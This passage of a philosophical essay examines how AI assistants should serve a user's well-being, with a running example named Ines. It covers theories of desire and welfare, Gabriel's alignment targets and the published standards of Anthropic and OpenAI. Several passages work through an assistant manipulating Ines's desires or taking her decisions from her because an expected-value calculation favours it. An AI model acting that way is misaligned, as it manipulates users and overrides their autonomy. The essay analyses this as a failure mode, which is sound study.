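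In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann try to define the bad kind of change. Their mildest example is a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They define a system as overriding a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour scores badly by that function. Because the function stays the same, her new behaviour counts as a departure from what she wants rather than evidence that she wants something new.

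A system can have a reason to override someone even when it is almost certain what she wants. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that Ines's present desires are the right standard, but allows a 1% chance that the right standard is whatever desires it gives her. Leaving her alone is worth 10. Giving her a craving that is very easy to satisfy is worth 9.5 by her present desires and 100 by the new ones. The expected value of changing her is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, which is higher than the value of leaving her alone, so the assistant changes her.

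Ines's lapses would add to the assistant's incentive to take over. If her own choices achieve only 7 out of a possible 10, the assistant gains 3 by making them for her. Smitha Milli and others argued in 2017 that a robot serving a person's preferences should not blindly obey when that person is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann describe taking control away from the person as the darker side of that argument.

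Their definition has no neutral baseline. If an assistant doesn't correct Ines's lapses, she does worse by her own desires, so failing to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her. They acknowledge that the definition does not capture mental integrity or self-determination. Carroll and colleagues avoid the baseline problem by comparing everything with a system that does nothing, but it is unclear what doing nothing means for an assistant that Ines already talks to every day.

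### Which theories can call this a harm

Suppose an assistant gradually persuades Ines to give up walking for a quiz that it can supply every evening, and she comes to enjoy the quiz more than she ever enjoyed walking. On Heathwood's theory, this seems to do her no lasting harm. She may have wanted very much to keep her love of walking, but because of concurrence, that desire stops counting once she has lost it. Lukas drops concurrence, so he can count the frustration of her old desire, but only as one frustrated desire against years of satisfied ones.

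On a global desire theory, the change is bad for Ines if she still wants, for her life as a whole, to be someone who walks. If the assistant changes that desire too, the new life is better for her on Bykvist's comparison. Raibley's requirement of a stable attachment would not rule out this result, since the change was slow, but Sumner's autonomy condition would if the assistant's influence counts as manipulation.

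For an idealising theorist, the answer depends on whether the extra information goes to Ines before the change or after it. Beforehand, she can object to losing a desire that wasn't based on a mistake, but afterwards she may approve of the loss, as Carlsmith's brainwashed person approves of the brainwashing.

Hedonists have no objection if the quiz is more pleasant, but objective-list theorists object if their list includes autonomy. Gabriel includes autonomy among the goods in the most widespread accounts of well-being.

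Someone whose theory implies that Ines was not harmed can still say that the assistant wronged her by making a decision that was hers to make. This seems to explain better what is wrong in her case and in Alice's, because we don't have to deny that they are content. But we then need to explain which influences are legitimate. Giving someone accurate facts usually is, but accuracy alone may not be enough, as Carlsmith's novel without errors shows.

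### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

Gabriel compares six things that an AI system could follow. A system that follows *instructions* literally can go wrong as King Midas's wish did, when everything he touched turned to gold. One that follows *expressed intentions* acts on what the person meant, which may be misinformed or harmful.

*Revealed preferences*, which a system infers from behaviour, can reflect addiction, ignorance or a wish to see others fail. They can also reflect desires that people have lowered to fit their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who grow up with little hope and become reconciled to deprivation. An assistant that inferred what these people wanted from what they chose would help to keep them deprived.

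*Informed preferences* are idealised desires, and Gabriel makes the familiar objection that they can still be harmful. Also requiring desires to be reasonable, as Sidgwick does, would exclude a desire to count blades of grass, but Gabriel thinks people agree too little about which ends are worthwhile to build a system on that requirement.

He finds more agreement about *interests*, meaning what is objectively good for a person, such as health, security, education and relationships. A system that promoted these would not help people harm themselves. But the agreement covers little beyond the core of a good life. An assistant could appeal to it if Ines were walking on a broken ankle, but if she is healthy and has friends, the assistant can't use it to judge whether walking the streets adds anything to her life.

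Interests also leave out what people owe one another, so Gabriel's last target is *values*, under which a system does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Moral principles can combine the other targets. Under Mill's principle, for instance, a person can direct the system as she likes as long as this doesn't harm others.

For Ines, this has a clear advantage over following interests alone, because the assistant could think her plan bad for her and still have a principled reason to help. But someone has to choose the principles, and a society that valued productive weekends might choose ones under which the assistant should discourage her. Gabriel proposes looking for fair ways to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

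### The standard of a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to making preferences the target of alignment at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often for one situation at a time, and that some options may be impossible to rank.

They accept that informed preferences can account for changes of mind that come from learning. But people's preferences can also change because they drift, adapt to their surroundings or deliberately take up a new way of life, and the later preferences may then be no better informed than the earlier ones. Ines could come to love her new country this way. Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but Micah Carroll is an author of both papers, so the agreement is not independent.

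Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose system follow the norms of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It puts her values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people. If someone wants to hurt others, it might try to calm them and refuse to help.

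They argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate a language model's answers usually judge how well each answer follows instructions or how harmless it is, not what they want for their own lives. Their ratings are evidence about what good assistance is, but the system still has to learn what each user wants.

The proposal fits version C well because it lets the assistant be useful without first working out which life is better. It helps less with the phone game. To put Ines's values ahead of her request for the game, the assistant must already have decided that her morning regret expresses a value and her evening request does not. That decision is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation cannot supply.

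Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also leave society to agree on the content of the role. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that this leaves the groups concerned to state their values. The result may depend on whether a group has the institutions to deliberate, which could make existing inequalities worse. People with unusual plans may not form a group at all. Hardly anyone else wants to walk every street, so the public may agree on what good assistance is without considering anyone like Ines.

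### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Developers of widely used assistants have had to choose a standard in the meantime. In January 2026, Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* reported that Anthropic was overhauling the document that shapes how its Claude models behave. *Claude’s Constitution* combines several standards for a user's interests. Claude should attend to the user's immediate desires, the goals behind them and her unstated preferences. It should also respect her right to make decisions within her own life, and give "appropriate weight" to her long-term flourishing. Anthropic does not turn these standards into a formula, because it generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules.

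Anthropic considers it acceptable for someone to rely on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. A person who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, and then relying on Claude is fine, but not if they have said they want to improve their skills. Anthropic also warns against products that serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and against paternalism and imposing a particular idea of what is good for someone. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can say so but should try to fix it the way the user asked.

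In Ines's case, this would mostly match the table. In version A, Claude could tell her that it doubts the project is worth her weekends, and then plan the routes. In version B, her long-term flourishing and honesty are both reasons to tell her about the prize.

The test of reflection is a modest form of idealisation, so it leaves open how much reflection to imagine and which of Ines's attitudes to start from. Carlsmith, who raised those questions about idealised values, wrote significant parts of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anthropic's partial answer is that Claude can draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being good for someone, which includes the view that flattery, manipulation and moralising are wrong. That wisdom is a sensible guide to how an assistant should treat Ines, but it tends to favour ordinary lives, so it is a poor guide to whether her project is good for her.

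OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). It covers conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, along with defaults for honesty and personality (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier update, stressed customisation and the freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions, with guardrails against real harm. These commitments favour helping Ines in version A, where there is little harm to prevent. But a commitment to her freedom does not by itself determine how to weigh what she wants tonight against her long-term interests or what she would endorse on reflection.

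Both companies distinguish their published standards from what their models do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and Guo and Wolfe introduced tests of how well models follow the Spec. Such tests can show whether a model followed the Spec, but not whether users were better off as a result.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an older version of the spec, describes a five-level chain of command for deciding whose instructions come first. Such a ranking can settle a conflict between a company that builds on the model and a person who uses it, but not the conflict over the phone game, because Ines has the same rank when she asks for the lock in the morning as when she wants it off at night.
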